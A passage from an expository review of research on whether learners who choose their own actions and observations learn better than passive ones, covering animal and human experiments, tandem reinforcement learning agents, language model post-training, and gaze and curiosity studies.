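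The kittens with a paralyzed eye had chosen where to walk for a year, so they were active learners by any ordinary standard, but they still could not steer with that eye. Cats that had grown up in the light before the same surgery could, so eye movements were important for learning the skill but not for using it. This is better evidence for an enabling role of movement than the carousel experiment, although the groups were small and the ability tested was again steering and reaching.

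Hein also came close to separating commands from feedback. In two kittens, he removed one eye and cut the nerve that carries feedback from the other eye's muscles. The remaining eye moved normally, so the brain was still sending commands and could in principle keep copies of them, called efference copies. Neither kitten learned to guide its movements by sight. If this preliminary result holds up, an animal at first needs to sense where its eye is pointing as well as have efference copies. A robot's joint sensors provide similar information, which engineers can record for a passive learner.

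### Relearning to reach through a prism

Adults who look through a prism that shifts the scene sideways miss what they reach for. With practice they improve, and when the prism comes off they miss in the opposite direction. In 1958 Held and Hein had people watch one of their own hands through such a prism while they moved it, while an experimenter moved it, or while it lay still. Only the people who moved their own hands corrected for the shift. Held and Bossom (1961) found the same difference between people who wore prisms while walking around and people who wore them while an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair.

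Held and Mikaelian (1964) tested whether the passengers failed to adapt because they could not control where they went. They let people drive the wheelchair themselves, and the drivers did not adapt either. This counts against the view that control by itself helps. Held's explanation was that the brain learns which visual change follows which command, and that it can learn little about the consequences of walking from commands for pushing wheels.

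The difference between active and passive movement then proved hard to reproduce. At least seven studies between 1964 and 1979 found that people adapted about equally well in both conditions, and two found adaptation with no movement at all. Critics of Held pointed out that a person wearing prisms sees their hand in one place and feels it in another no matter who moves it, and that noticing this conflict could be enough to cause adaptation. By the late 1970s most researchers had concluded that active movement could speed up adaptation but was not essential.

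The conflict between seen and felt position does not explain one of Held's results. Some prisms make straight lines look curved, and people partly adapt just by staring at such lines. Held and Rekosh (1963) removed that cue by having people look at a scene of only scattered spots. After walking around in the prisms, people saw straight lines as curved the other way. People who rode along the same route in a cart or wheelchair showed a much smaller aftereffect. Without lines, the distortion shows only in how the spots shift as the person moves, which is the kind of regularity O'Regan and Noë had in mind.

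The people in the prism experiments were adjusting skills they had acquired in childhood, not learning what "straight" or "left" means. The experiments are therefore about skilled behavior and how quickly it adapts.

### When one's own movement settles an ambiguity

Self-generated input improves some judgments and not others partly because movement adds missing information only in some cases. As with Lenay's light sensor, judging distance from a point's apparent shift requires knowing how far one has moved. A sideways move of m shifts a point at distance D by about m / D radians, so a 10-centimeter move shifts a point one meter away as much as a 20-centimeter move shifts a point two meters away. A stationary viewer watching a replay sees only the shift and can't tell the two cases apart.

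Tummala and Hartmann cite studies in which people judged distance more accurately when their own movement produced the motion on the retina than when they sat still and saw the same motion replayed. Judgments of a surface's slant and of distance by ear showed similar benefits. Moving their own hands made little difference to how well people judged a surface's roughness, and it made them worse at judging flat patterns by touch. Tummala and Hartmann suggest that the brain damps touch signals during movement, or that guiding the finger takes up attention. Another possibility for roughness is that the vibration on the skin already contains most of the information people need, leaving no ambiguity for movement to resolve.

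A replay removes both the choice to move and the knowledge of having moved. Mark Wexler's 2003 experiments came closer to separating the possible causes. He showed people the same ambiguous pattern of visual motion while they moved their heads, while an experimenter moved them, or while they wheeled themselves along by hand in a wheelchair. What they saw differed between these conditions. Because the wheelchair users had initiated their own movement, Wexler concluded that the details of the motor command mattered, not just whether there was one. However, these studies show effects on what adults perceive in the moment, and they didn't require anyone to learn a new distinction.

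### Choosing the examples

Category learning is a more direct test of concepts, because people start without the distinction and have to acquire it. In *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (Markant and Gureckis, 2010), 180 students learned which of two television channels an imaginary antenna received. Each antenna was a circle with a line across it, and the circle's size and the line's angle varied. The channel depended on one of these features for half the students and on a combination of both for the other half. One group designed the antennas whose channel they wanted to know. A second group saw random examples, and a third, yoked group saw the first group's examples in the same order. Students completed eight rounds of 16 examples, with a test after each round.

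The choosers were more accurate than both other groups on both kinds of rule. The yoked group saw the same examples as the choosers but did no better than the group with random examples. The most informative examples in this task lie close to the true boundary between the channels, and choosers who sampled closer to it scored higher. Among choosers, the correlation between distance from the boundary and accuracy was −0.42 for the simple rule and −0.80 for the combined one. For their yoked partners, the correlations were 0.36 and −0.05, so on the simple rule, those who received examples closer to the boundary scored lower, if anything.

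A likely reason is that choosers collect data that suits their own question, as with the mug and the kettle. When the chooser is testing sizes, a partner who suspects the angle sees antennas at similar angles switch channels and can't tell why. Markant and Gureckis call this a hypothesis-dependent sampling bias. They contrast it with the simpler explanation that choosing makes people more alert, and their models of hypothesis testing showed that the bias alone can make choosers learn better than people who watch their choices.

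Wandering attention may still partly explain why people do badly with random examples. *Modeling Active and Passive Hypothesis Testing in Category Learning with ACT-R*, by Dohnke and Russwinkel, describes a program whose attention doesn't wander. It stores one simple rule and picks examples near that rule's boundary. On the one-feature task, it came within 2.5 percentage points of people who chose their own examples. When given random examples, it beat people who also received random examples by 12.3 points, and it did better than when it chose its own. So choosing examples near one's own boundary does not help every learner that tests hypotheses.

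The advantage over random examples has replicated more consistently for simple one-feature rules than for two-feature rules. In Markant and Gureckis's larger 2014 study of 240 participants, choosing helped with one-feature rules but not with two-feature rules. MacDonald and Frank, in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the simple task online with 52 people. Choosers outperformed people given random examples by 0.73 standard deviations, versus 0.47 in the original. In a second experiment with about 200 people and a yoked group, choosers did better on both kinds of rule, as in 2010 but unlike in 2014.

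Differences in the experiments' length may explain some of the disagreement. The second online experiment stopped after two rounds, and in the 2010 study the choosers' lead on the combined rule was largest early on and then shrank. For that rule, choosing may mostly affect the speed of learning. For the simple rule, the gap did not close in the six-round online version, where people given random examples improved more slowly than choosers throughout. These scores come from a single session, so they can't show whether the passive learners would have ended up with a different concept if they had kept going.

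Choosing examples also does little for people who have the wrong kind of rule in mind. In *The impact of biased hypothesis generation on self-directed learning* (Markant, 2016), all 112 participants chose their own examples. With circles and angles, they scored 94% on one-feature rules and 71% on combined ones. With rectangles, whose height and width are easy to compare at a glance, the scores were 81% on one-feature rules and 88% on combined ones. Many of the people who did badly were still applying a rule of the wrong form after choosing over a hundred examples. There was no passive group, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of choosing, but it suggests that which concept a person acquires depends heavily on which distinctions come to mind first. MacDonald and Frank found an easy partial remedy, which was to show people random examples before letting them choose. This worked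 better than the reverse order.

### Working out what causes what

People learning about causes show a similar advantage, and the reasons for it are easier to separate. In *Learning Causal Structure*, Lagnado and Sloman asked people to infer a simple causal chain. Those who only watched treated the possible causes as independent of each other and consistently picked the wrong model, while those who could intervene did better. In the four experiments of Lagnado and Sloman's *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (2004), interveners again chose the right model more often, and the second and third experiments ruled out more informative data as the explanation.

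Intervening gives a learner information about timing. A person who flips a switch knows that whatever changes next came after the flip, while a bystander who sees only the final state of each trial has to guess the order. A recording could preserve the timing, so this difference is not a reason to expect passive learners in general to fail.

*The importance of decision making in causal learning from interventions* (Sobel and Kushnir, 2006) tested whether people learn more when they decide which interventions to make. Participants learned causal models better from interventions they had chosen themselves than from data another learner had generated or from interventions they carried out on instruction. Deciding what to try therefore seems to have helped beyond carrying out the action. This matches the touch study mentioned earlier, in which choosing a hand's path mattered more than moving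 the hand. Both results would be expected if people learn more when they have a question in mind before they see the result.

If that is right, the benefit should shrink when a watcher can tell what the other person is trying to find out. In *Intuitive experimentation in the physical world* (2018), Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people a simulated table on which pucks slid, collided, and attracted or repelled each other. Active learners could grab the pucks with a mouse to find out which were heavier or which forces acted between them. They were good at isolating the property they had to identify, and they judged it more accurately than people who watched the pucks move undisturbed. Yoked participants, who watched videos of an active learner's experiments, did worse than active learners in some contexts but not in others. They did not have to plan or carry out the experiments,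 and someone who sees one puck held next to another can often guess what the experiment is for.

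## Reinforcement learning agents trained on the same data with and without control

The kittens in the carousel differed in attention and in what their bodies were doing, as well as in control. Software agents can differ in control alone. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the carousel experiment with programs that play video games, and the passive programs mostly failed. The programs were simple by 2026 standards, but researchers have since found the same effect in newer ones.

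### Action values

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to get more of them. The agents in this experiment do this by estimating the value of each action. The value of action a in situation s, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. A neural network takes in the game screen and outputs a value for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, and occasionally takes a random one to explore.

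After each move, the agent stores a record of the situation, its action, the reward and the situation that followed. It learns by drawing batches of records from this store, which holds the latest million, and moving its estimates toward a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q̄(s′, b)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and b is the action with the highest estimated value in s′. The discount γ is slightly below 1. Q̄ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. The target therefore includes one of the agent's own estimates. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets an error about one situation spread to the situations that lead to it.

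### Two agents, one set of records

The tandem experiment pairs two networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Both train on the same batches in the same order, but only the active agent's moves produce the data. The passive agent plays separate test games but is not trained on them. The starting weights must differ because identical networks would stay identical throughout training.

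Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data that the active agent learned from. Ostrovski and colleagues found the same effect in small control tasks and with a more complex agent called R2D2. The two networks tended to assign similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but less similar values to the others. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states on average.

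That figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how often two active agents would disagree after learning separately. The choice of button also hardly matters in many moments of an Atari game. The test scores are better evidence of failure, but they are not evidence of a different goal, since both agents trained on the same reward and the passive one may have estimated it badly. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

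### An error that only trying can fix

Suppose a game consists of one choice. Going left earns 10 points and going right earns 2. An agent starts with the correct estimate for left, 10, but its estimate for right is 14. Whenever it sees the result of a move, it shifts its estimate for that move halfway toward the reward.

If the agent is active, it goes right and gets 2 points. Its estimate for going right falls to 14 + ½(2 − 14) = 8, which is less than 10, so it goes left from then on. The agent lost 8 points by going right, but it got the observation it needed to lower its estimate.

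Suppose a passive agent has the same starting estimates, but its active partner happens to estimate that going right is worth 3. The partner always goes left, so every record is about going left. After a million records, the passive agent still estimates that going right is worth 14, and in every test game it goes right and scores 2.

An estimate that was too low would have done no harm here, since an agent that valued going right at −5 would have gone left. Choosing the action with the highest estimate favors overestimates, which an active agent soon discovers by acting on them. An agent that corrects its own errors therefore has more than varied data, because its current mistakes determine what data it gets next.

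If the partner explored occasionally, going right once in a hundred games, that one record would bring the passive agent's estimate for going right down to 8, provided the agent stored each estimate separately. But a neural network uses the same weights to compute all its estimates, so the 99 records of going left may push the estimate for going right back up. Ostrovski and colleagues argue that this kind of faulty generalization to rarely tried actions is the main cause of the passive agents' failure.

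### Looking for the cause

Bootstrapping could have caused the failure, because the passive agent would also overvalue any earlier move that led to the choice between left and right. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent toward targets computed by the active network, so that both agents received the same inputs and targets. The passive agent stopped overestimating values but still failed in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore made the errors larger but was not their main source.

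The range of actions in the data mattered more. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent did better relative to it. Making the game itself random, by sometimes repeating the previous command instead of carrying out the new one, made little difference. Storing more old records mostly delayed the failure. Extra training on the same records made the passive agent worse, so it wasn't failing from too little training.

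In one test, the researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on records of the original's play. The two started with the same weights and policy, so at first the copy was learning from data it could have produced itself. Its play still deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. Once training began to change the copy's policy, the data no longer matched that policy and didn't show the results of the changes.

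The copy's play also collapsed when it was trained only to predict the frozen agent's later scores, without bootstrapping. Its predictions became accurate for the moves the frozen agent usually made. Low prediction error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a learner will act well, because acting depends on its estimates for moves that are rare in the data.

The evidence about the network's generalization is more mixed. In one test, the passive agent learned to match the active agent's values for every action, including those the active agent hadn't taken, and the gap shrank greatly and in some games closed. Ostrovski and colleagues also varied network size, but that result can't support either view because their main text reports a smaller gap for wider networks and a larger one for deeper networks, while their appendix reports the opposite.

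Finally, they let the passive agent play and train on a mix of its own data and the active agent's. When its own data made up 10% to 20% of the mix, the gap shrank substantially, and at half it disappeared. Self-correction may not fully explain the improvement, because the mix also contained a wider range of behavior than the active agent's data alone.

A later experiment, in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), separated the two explanations better. The passive agent played 10% of the training games, and both agents trained on the same batches from a shared store of all the games, so their data were equally varied. The passive agent was still clearly behind across 55 Atari games, so it mattered which agent had produced most of the data, and playing 10% of the games is not always enough to close the gap.

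### The borrowed layers

In the five-layer Atari networks, the lower four layers turn the screen into an internal code, and the last computes each action's value as a weighted sum of that code. In a 2021 experiment that bears directly on concepts, Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent use some of the active agent's lower layers and train only the layers above them. The more of those layers it used, the better it played, and when it trained only the last layer, it performed on par with the active agent.

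The active agent may have learned the right distinctions, and the passive agent may have lacked only those, in which case control would matter for concepts. But an agent that trains only its last layer can also go wrong in far fewer ways, whoever trained the layers below, because it can't change which screens its code represents as similar. Perhaps the passive agent's own code was good enough, and its mistakes came from the values it learned on top of that code.

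The copied agent fits this second explanation. It started with the active agent's entire representation, but its play still collapsed when it trained more than the last layer. The extra training may have damaged the representation, though, so this doesn't rule out the first explanation. Representation and values are also hard to separate in these networks. Active training had shaped the lower layers so that a weighted sum of their output would give good values, so an agent that copies those layers also copies much of what it needs to estimate values.

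Running the exchange in the other direction would help to show whether the passive agent's representation is the problem. Researchers could freeze the passive agent's lower layers and let an active agent train a new last layer through its own play. If that agent played well, the frozen layers must already have contained the distinctions needed to play well. If it played badly, while a similar agent with frozen layers from active training did well, the problem would be in the passive agent's representation.

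Lin and colleagues provide indirect evidence that representations are at least part of the problem. They had each agent in a group also learn the other agents' action values. This extra task could affect an agent's own choices only through the layers that both tasks used. It narrowed the gap between agents that shared data and agents that learned alone, from roughly 3,000 points to about 500 in one simulated walking task. Better representations evidently help, but the experiment doesn't show which distinctions were missing.

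*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared active and passive versions of DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model to predict its environment and then trains its policy on sequences generated by that model. Passive agents again did worse on many of the 31 tasks. When the researchers gave the passive agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step, the gap almost vanished in a hopping task but remained large in a task with a four-legged robot.

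A shared world model was therefore not always enough, but the model may still be part of the reason. The active agent's model is most accurate where that agent goes, while a passive agent learns from data that partly reflects another agent's habits. In a maze, the states along the active agent's final route had appeared a median of 650 times in the training data, compared with 54.5 for a passive agent that had all the records from the start and 37 for one that received them in the same order as the active agent. A policy that leaves the familiar route trains on imagined events that may be wrong, and nothing returns it to that route.

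### When recorded data is enough

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of records, while an online agent keeps collecting new ones. Offline training can still succeed despite the tandem results. When Chen, Shi and colleagues trained passive agents on records from an agent rewarded for exploring, the passive agents generally did better than the explorer, and in some tasks they matched agents trained online for the task. On harder tasks, pure exploration produced too few useful records, and a reward that combined exploration with the task worked better.

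Passive agents trained on the later, more expert half of an active agent's records did worse than those trained on all of them, because the expert half contained fewer mistakes and recoveries. Letting passive agents collect about 10% of the data themselves largely restored their performance. When they collected new data only after their world model began to predict their own test runs badly, they needed about 6% on average. Engineers can therefore replace some of a robot's own practice with recorded demonstrations that include exploration as well as success.

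Wide coverage is not always sufficient, though. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained offline agents on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot tasks. They simplified the observations and made sure the data covered what the tasks required. They tested four standard methods, including behavior cloning, which doesn't estimate values. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at one that involved moving eight cubes. Much larger networks didn't solve the problem.

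Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. They illustrate this with a combination lock, a long chain of states in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. With ordinary bootstrapping, information about the goal passes back one step at a time, and errors accumulate. Agents whose targets spanned 64 steps made much smaller errors. In the robot tasks, longer targets and intermediate goals brought large improvements, and intermediate goals also helped imitation. These results show that some failures of passive learning come from the algorithm and not from the lack of control. The experiments compare only offline methods, however, so they don't show that an agent with control would have done better. Long tasks remain difficult, and *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) introduces another method for shortening the chain of estimates, which performs better than earlier ones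 on the longest tasks.

### Language models that learn from their own text

Researchers make a similar distinction when they train language models after pretraining. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls training on-policy if the current model produced the text it learns from, and off-policy if the text came from elsewhere. The distinction between online and offline is separate and concerns whether new data keeps arriving. A common off-policy method trains a small student model on text from a stronger teacher. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the student must later continue its own text, including flawed text unlike anything the teacher wrote. An imitating robot has the same problem when it drifts away from its demonstrations.

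The closest equivalent of the tandem experiment found little difference. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varied whether the student model or its teacher wrote the training text, independently of the training objective and the learning rate. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did. How much the student forgot of its other skills depended mainly on the learning rate. Students that learned from their own text scored 10% to 15% higher on a harder version of an arithmetic puzzle, but this advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning. All the students were small models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

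The type of feedback may explain why the gap was so small. At each point in the text, the teacher gave a probability for every possible next word, so the student also learned about words that nobody had chosen. The passive Atari agent also did much better when it learned values for every action. If this explanation is right, control should matter most when feedback covers only the actions taken.

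Studies that give feedback only on complete answers tend to find a larger difference. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved a model's old skills better than training on answers from an outside source, even when both taught the new task equally well. The paper's explanation is that a model trained on its own answers (on-policy data) reinforces some of what it already does, and so changes less. But a model trained passively on the outputs of another model that had gone through reinforcement learning kept its old skills just as well.

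*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that supervised training on text recorded during another model's reinforcement learning greatly reduced forgetting. Having the model write new training answers at the start of each pass through the data also greatly reduced forgetting, but answers written only once, before training, were not enough. The benefit therefore depends on training data that stays close to what the learner would currently produce, and another model can sometimes supply such data.

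Tasks differ in how fresh the data must be. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a model learning to give shorter solutions kept its accuracy when it continually wrote new training answers, but lost accuracy when it wrote them in only seven large batches. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a model gained much less from preferences between another model's answers than from preferences between its own. However, the method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) matched or beat a standard on-policy method in mathematics and programming. It reuses answers sampled earlier in training, so it is off-policy but not passive in the sense of the tandem experiment.

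Pretraining may also make outside data more similar to what the model would produce itself. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) argues that a model pretrained on human code already writes much like the people whose recorded programs it later learns from, so offline training is effectively on-policy. If this hypothesis is right, it would help explain why passive training works better for language models than for an Atari agent that starts with random weights.

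A model trained on its own text may not learn to correct its mistakes. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained student models on their own attempts at mathematics problems that they often failed, while a teacher model supplied probabilities for the next word. The students' accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even as their predictions moved closer to the teacher's. The same method raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%. The cause of the difference is uncertain because the main test had only 30 problems and the successful comparison used different models as well as easier problems. Yang and colleagues suggest that when a solution already contains a wrong step, the teacher shows how to continue from that step but not that it was wrong. An agent that goes right in the game with two choices gets clearer feedback, because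 it expects 14 points and receives 2.

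## How gaze and curiosity change what is learned

The passive Atari agents failed largely because their data did not show them the results of their own mistakes. Choosing observations can also help in a simpler way, by giving the learner better data. To isolate that benefit, researchers keep the learning rule fixed and vary only what the learner sees. Any benefit must then come from the data, so a passive learner trained on a recording of the same data should benefit too. The exception would be data that suits only the learner that chose it, a mismatch that may have held back many yoked human learners. Few studies of gaze or curiosity test for this exception, though some come close by accident.

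### Through a toddler's eyes

*Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2024) tested whether toddlers look at things in a way that makes good training data. The researchers used recordings of 38 toddlers and their caregivers, who wore head cameras and eye trackers while playing with the same 24 toys for about 15 minutes. From each video frame, they cut out a square 14 degrees wide around the point where the wearer was looking, to approximate the center of the visual field.

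The researchers then trained neural networks on these crops without labels. The training rule gives similar internal codes to frames that occur close together in time. If a toddler turns a toy truck around while watching it, the network receives frames of the front and then the back within a second or two, and it learns to represent them alike. The researchers then froze the trained network and fitted a simple classifier to identify the toy from the network's code. The classifier's accuracy shows which toys the code distinguishes, though the network itself never uses those differences.

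Networks trained on the toddlers' gaze reached 86.3%. Crops from the center of the camera image, which move with the head but not the eyes, gave 83.8%, and crops from random places gave 73.6%. A much wider crop from the center, 480 pixels across instead of 128, gave 78.4%. Narrowing the view added about 5 points, and following the eyes added another 2.5. Toddlers apparently do much of the selecting by turning their heads and holding toys in front of their faces.

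The comparison with random crops probably exaggerates the value of gaze. Random crops jump from one object to another, so the training rule gives similar codes to unrelated things. The test pictures also came from moments when someone was fixating on a toy, so they resembled the gaze-centered training crops more than the other crops.

Adults' gaze produced nearly the same accuracy as toddlers' gaze, 85.1%, when the researchers pooled the recordings. When they trained a separate network on each person's recording, the toddlers' recordings gave significantly better results. Toddlers looked longer at the objects they were holding, the only measure of looking on which they differed reliably from adults. The toddlers' data also worked best when the rule matched frames up to 1.5 seconds apart, while lengthening the interval at all made the adults' results worse. The toddlers' advantage therefore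 came partly from how they handled the toys, keeping one in view and turning it.

The networks in this study learned passively from views that toddlers had chosen, a control that most other studies lack. The results show that recorded gaze can improve a passive learner's representation, even though the toddlers could not have chosen views to suit the networks, which started from random weights. Yu and colleagues did not train a network that chose its own views, so we can't tell whether it would have learned more. The toddlers' choices were not the best possible ones, because the network's codes for different toys separated more clearly when the researchers kept only the moments when the wearer was fixating a toy.

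### Representations that fit their own gaze

In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) built a network that chooses its own views. It takes four glimpses of a photograph, each sharp in the middle and coarse toward the edges. It adds information from each glimpse to an internal map of the picture, and a gaze policy uses the map to pick the next point. The policy's reward is the amount by which each glimpse reduces the network's error on its task. For instance, a glimpse that reduces the error from 1.2 to 0.9 gives a reward of 0.3, before some rescaling.

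This reward trains only the part of the network that picks the points. The rest learns from the task error alone, by the same rule as a comparison network that looks at random points. Gaze can therefore change the representation only by changing which glimpses the network receives, so this comparison isolates the effect of data selection better than most.

Hassler and colleagues then swapped the gaze policies at test time. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

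| Training | Tested on random points | Tested on points from a learned gaze policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| Its own gaze policy | 63.3% | 68.5% |

Better glimpses at test time raised accuracy by 2.6 points even for the network trained on random glimpses. Training with a gaze policy added another 2.2 points, but only when a similar policy also chose the test glimpses. With random test glimpses, the network trained with a gaze policy did slightly worse than the one trained on random glimpses. Its accuracy also fell to 65.5% when a network trained on a different task chose its glimpses. Its representation had become better suited to the views it usually got, but not better for every purpose.

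The results were similar when the task was to label every pixel in a scene. Networks trained with their own gaze policy scored 1.5 points higher on one dataset and 0.8 points higher on another than networks given learned gaze only at test time.

Hassler and colleagues suggest two reasons for the benefit. The gaze policy may supply more informative pictures, or the network's memory may learn to combine glimpses better when they fall on meaningful places. A passive learner trained on the same glimpses could benefit in both ways. But the researchers gave the recorded gaze to the other network only during testing, so the study lacks a yoked control.

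Part of its result is predictable, since a yoked network with the same starting weights would end up with the same representation. One with different starting weights might fall behind, but probably much less than the passive Atari agents did, because each glimpse comes with the correct answer to the task, so a wrong guess gets corrected whichever network picked the point. Many different ways of looking also seem to work well. Given the same earlier glimpses, networks with different random starts chose next points that were on average at least 20% of the picture's width apart, yet their accuracy on ImageNet varied by only about 0.3 percentage points.

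Choosing glimpses also matters only because the network can't see everything at once. A similar network that received the whole picture, with the same total number of pixels, scored 70.5%, better than any network in the table.

Robots could make the yoked test easy to run. Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Eye, Robot*, recorded demonstrations with a 360-degree camera and used them to train gaze and arm policies, much as EyeRobot 2.0 later did. Researchers could save the views that the gaze policy chose and train a second arm policy on them. *Eye, Robot* instead compared a moving gaze with cameras mounted on the wrist or outside the robot. Hari and colleagues made similar comparisons with EyeRobot 2.0. On tasks where the grasped object blocked the wrist cameras, robots with a moving gaze succeeded 48% of the time, against 22% for robots that relied on those cameras. These results show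 that the chosen views are useful, but a passive arm policy trained on the same views might have done equally well.

### When a robot bothers to look

A representation fitted to one direction of gaze can prevent a robot from learning to look around. *LEAP* (Gökbakan, Caron and Souères, 2026) describes how a network that has learned from a forward-facing camera receives unfamiliar images when the camera turns. The robot then performs worse, so training discourages turning the camera before the robot can learn to use the new view.

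They solved this by replacing the learned encoder with a fixed geometric calculation that converts each depth image into a map of the ground around the robot, so a pit gets the same entry from any viewing angle. In simulation, a robot with a movable camera had to find a goal on terrain full of pits, dead ends and narrow bridges. Its reward depended only on where its body went, not on where it looked.

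Gökbakan and colleagues trained four versions of an agent with the same network design. The version that controlled its own camera reached the goal in 92.7% of trials on new terrain. The success rate was 74.2% for a version whose camera swept back and forth automatically, 34.5% for one with a fixed, level camera, and 97.3% for one that received the true map of the terrain.

The benefit of controlling the camera depended on where the hazards were. Among tall pillars, which a level camera can see, the fixed version succeeded 97.7% of the time and the active one 98.8%. The sweeping version succeeded only 75.0% of the time because it kept looking away from the obstacles ahead. On a slope with sunken bridges, the fixed version succeeded only 2.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the sweeping version and 93.8% for the active one. The sweeping camera covers the surroundings thoroughly, but the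 robot's detailed map loses half of its evidence in about a second, so the robot also has to look at the right moment.

The version with the true map could also move its camera, but the camera drifted into a corner and stayed there. Looking around was useful only for getting information, and it disappeared when the map already supplied that information. The looking around is a measured behavior, but like the knifefish's extra movements, it need not reflect a preference for exploring.

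LEAP is weaker evidence about concepts because people designed the robot's map. Even the fixed-camera version was an active learner in our sense, since it trained on the results of its own walks. Gökbakan and colleagues did not train a passive policy on the active robot's recorded maps, movements and rewards. If such a policy failed, the cause might be that it overvalued actions it never got to try, as the Atari agents did, rather than that it had a poorer representation of the terrain.

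### Three ways to reward curiosity

The gaze policies described so far were rewarded for helping with a task. A curious agent instead gets an intrinsic reward for observations that should improve its world model. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano et al., 2020) compares several such rewards. Three are easy to confuse because each is meant to measure how much the agent can learn.

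A hypothetical robot is in a room with a button that always lights a lamp and a screen that turns black or white at random.

**Prediction error** rewards the robot for being surprised:

r = −log₂ p(what happened | situation, action)

If the robot's model gives the lamp a 50% chance of lighting, the reward for the first press is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. Once the model gives it a 95% chance, a press that lights the lamp brings a reward of only 0.07 bits. The reward for looking at the screen stays at 1 bit per look, because no model can predict the screen with better than even odds.

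**Information gain** rewards the robot for changing its beliefs about how the world works:

r = Σ p(h | old and new data) × log₂ [p(h | old and new data) / p(h | old data)]

The sum runs over the hypotheses h the robot is considering. Suppose it thinks the button either always lights the lamp or never does, with equal probability. When the lamp lights, the probability of "always" rises from 0.5 to 1, which earns the robot 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. The next press doesn't change the probabilities, so it earns 0. If the robot already knows that the screen is random, looking at it also earns 0.

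**Learning progress** rewards the robot for improving its predictions:

r = error of the old model − error of the new model

The errors before and after training are measured on the same observation. If training raises the predicted chance of the lamp lighting from 50% to 80%, the error falls from 1 bit to 0.32, and the robot earns 0.68. If more training raises it to 95%, the robot earns another 0.25. The error for the screen stays at 1 bit, so the robot earns 0 from the screen.

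Information gain comes closest to what the designer wants, but it is hard to calculate for a large neural network because it requires probabilities over all the weights the network might have. Prediction error needs only the current model, but it can leave an agent stuck watching noise. Learning progress avoids that problem in principle and needs only two versions of the model, an old one and a new one, but the designer must choose how old the old one should be. If the two are nearly identical, the reward is close to zero everywhere. Kim and colleagues address this by using a slowly moving average of all the earlier models as the old one.

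### Curious agents and random ones

*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to show that curiosity could improve an agent's visual representation as well as its exploration. The simulated agent moved around a room and could push objects within two meters. Its world model was an inverse dynamics model. A second network, the self-model, learned to predict the world model's errors, and the agent favored actions for which the self-model predicted large errors.

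At first the agent mostly moved around, and its prediction errors fell as it learned the effects of its own movement. The errors then rose because it had begun to seek out objects, whose behavior is harder to predict. It eventually had an object within reach in about 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random.

Haber and colleagues tested the representations on pictures from randomly acting agents, so the test did not just repeat what the curious agent had chosen to see. They fitted simple classifiers to each agent's representations. In identifying which of 16 shapes was shown, the classifiers were 28.5% accurate for the curious agent and 12.3% for the random agent, while guessing would give about 6%. When the agents had trained with two objects in the room, the figures were 39.7% and 16.1%. The curious agent was also better at inferring the forces it had applied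 to objects, with 51.1% accuracy against 42.1%. The agents were equally good at detecting whether an object was present, and the random agent was slightly better at inferring movement when no object was near.

The curious agent thus did better mostly on distinctions related to its extra experience. This is good evidence that selecting data changes a representation, but the agent it was compared with hardly ever encountered an object. Haber and colleagues did not train another network on the curious agent's recordings, and such a network could well have learned the same distinctions.

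The classifiers could use codes from the self-model as well as from the world model. In one variant, the world model's encoder stayed frozen at its random starting weights, and the curious agent still reached 22.0% on the 16 shapes. Some of the useful features may therefore have come from learning to predict errors. To isolate the effect of control, the comparison would need a passive learner that also trains a self-model.

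Kim and colleagues studied a more limited kind of choice. Their agent stood in the middle of a virtual room and could only turn. The simple objects around it stood still, moved back and forth, wandered at random or behaved like animals or people, for example by chasing each other. The agent could see only one of these behaviors at a time, so its world model depended on how it divided its attention.

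Kim and colleagues scored each method by the inverse of its world model's final error on situations they had designed. Agents rewarded for learning progress, measured against the moving average of the model, scored on average 7.8 times as high as agents that turned at random. When progress was measured against a recent copy of the model instead, agents scored 2.2 times as high as the random ones. Agents rewarded for prediction error scored only 0.62 times as high. These averages are rough, since the best one has a standard error of 3.6 and the researchers' graphs show the best five of ten runs. Still, the difference between the kinds of curiosity is large, and it suggests that freedom to choose observations can make a world model worse when the agent is rewarded for the wrong thing.

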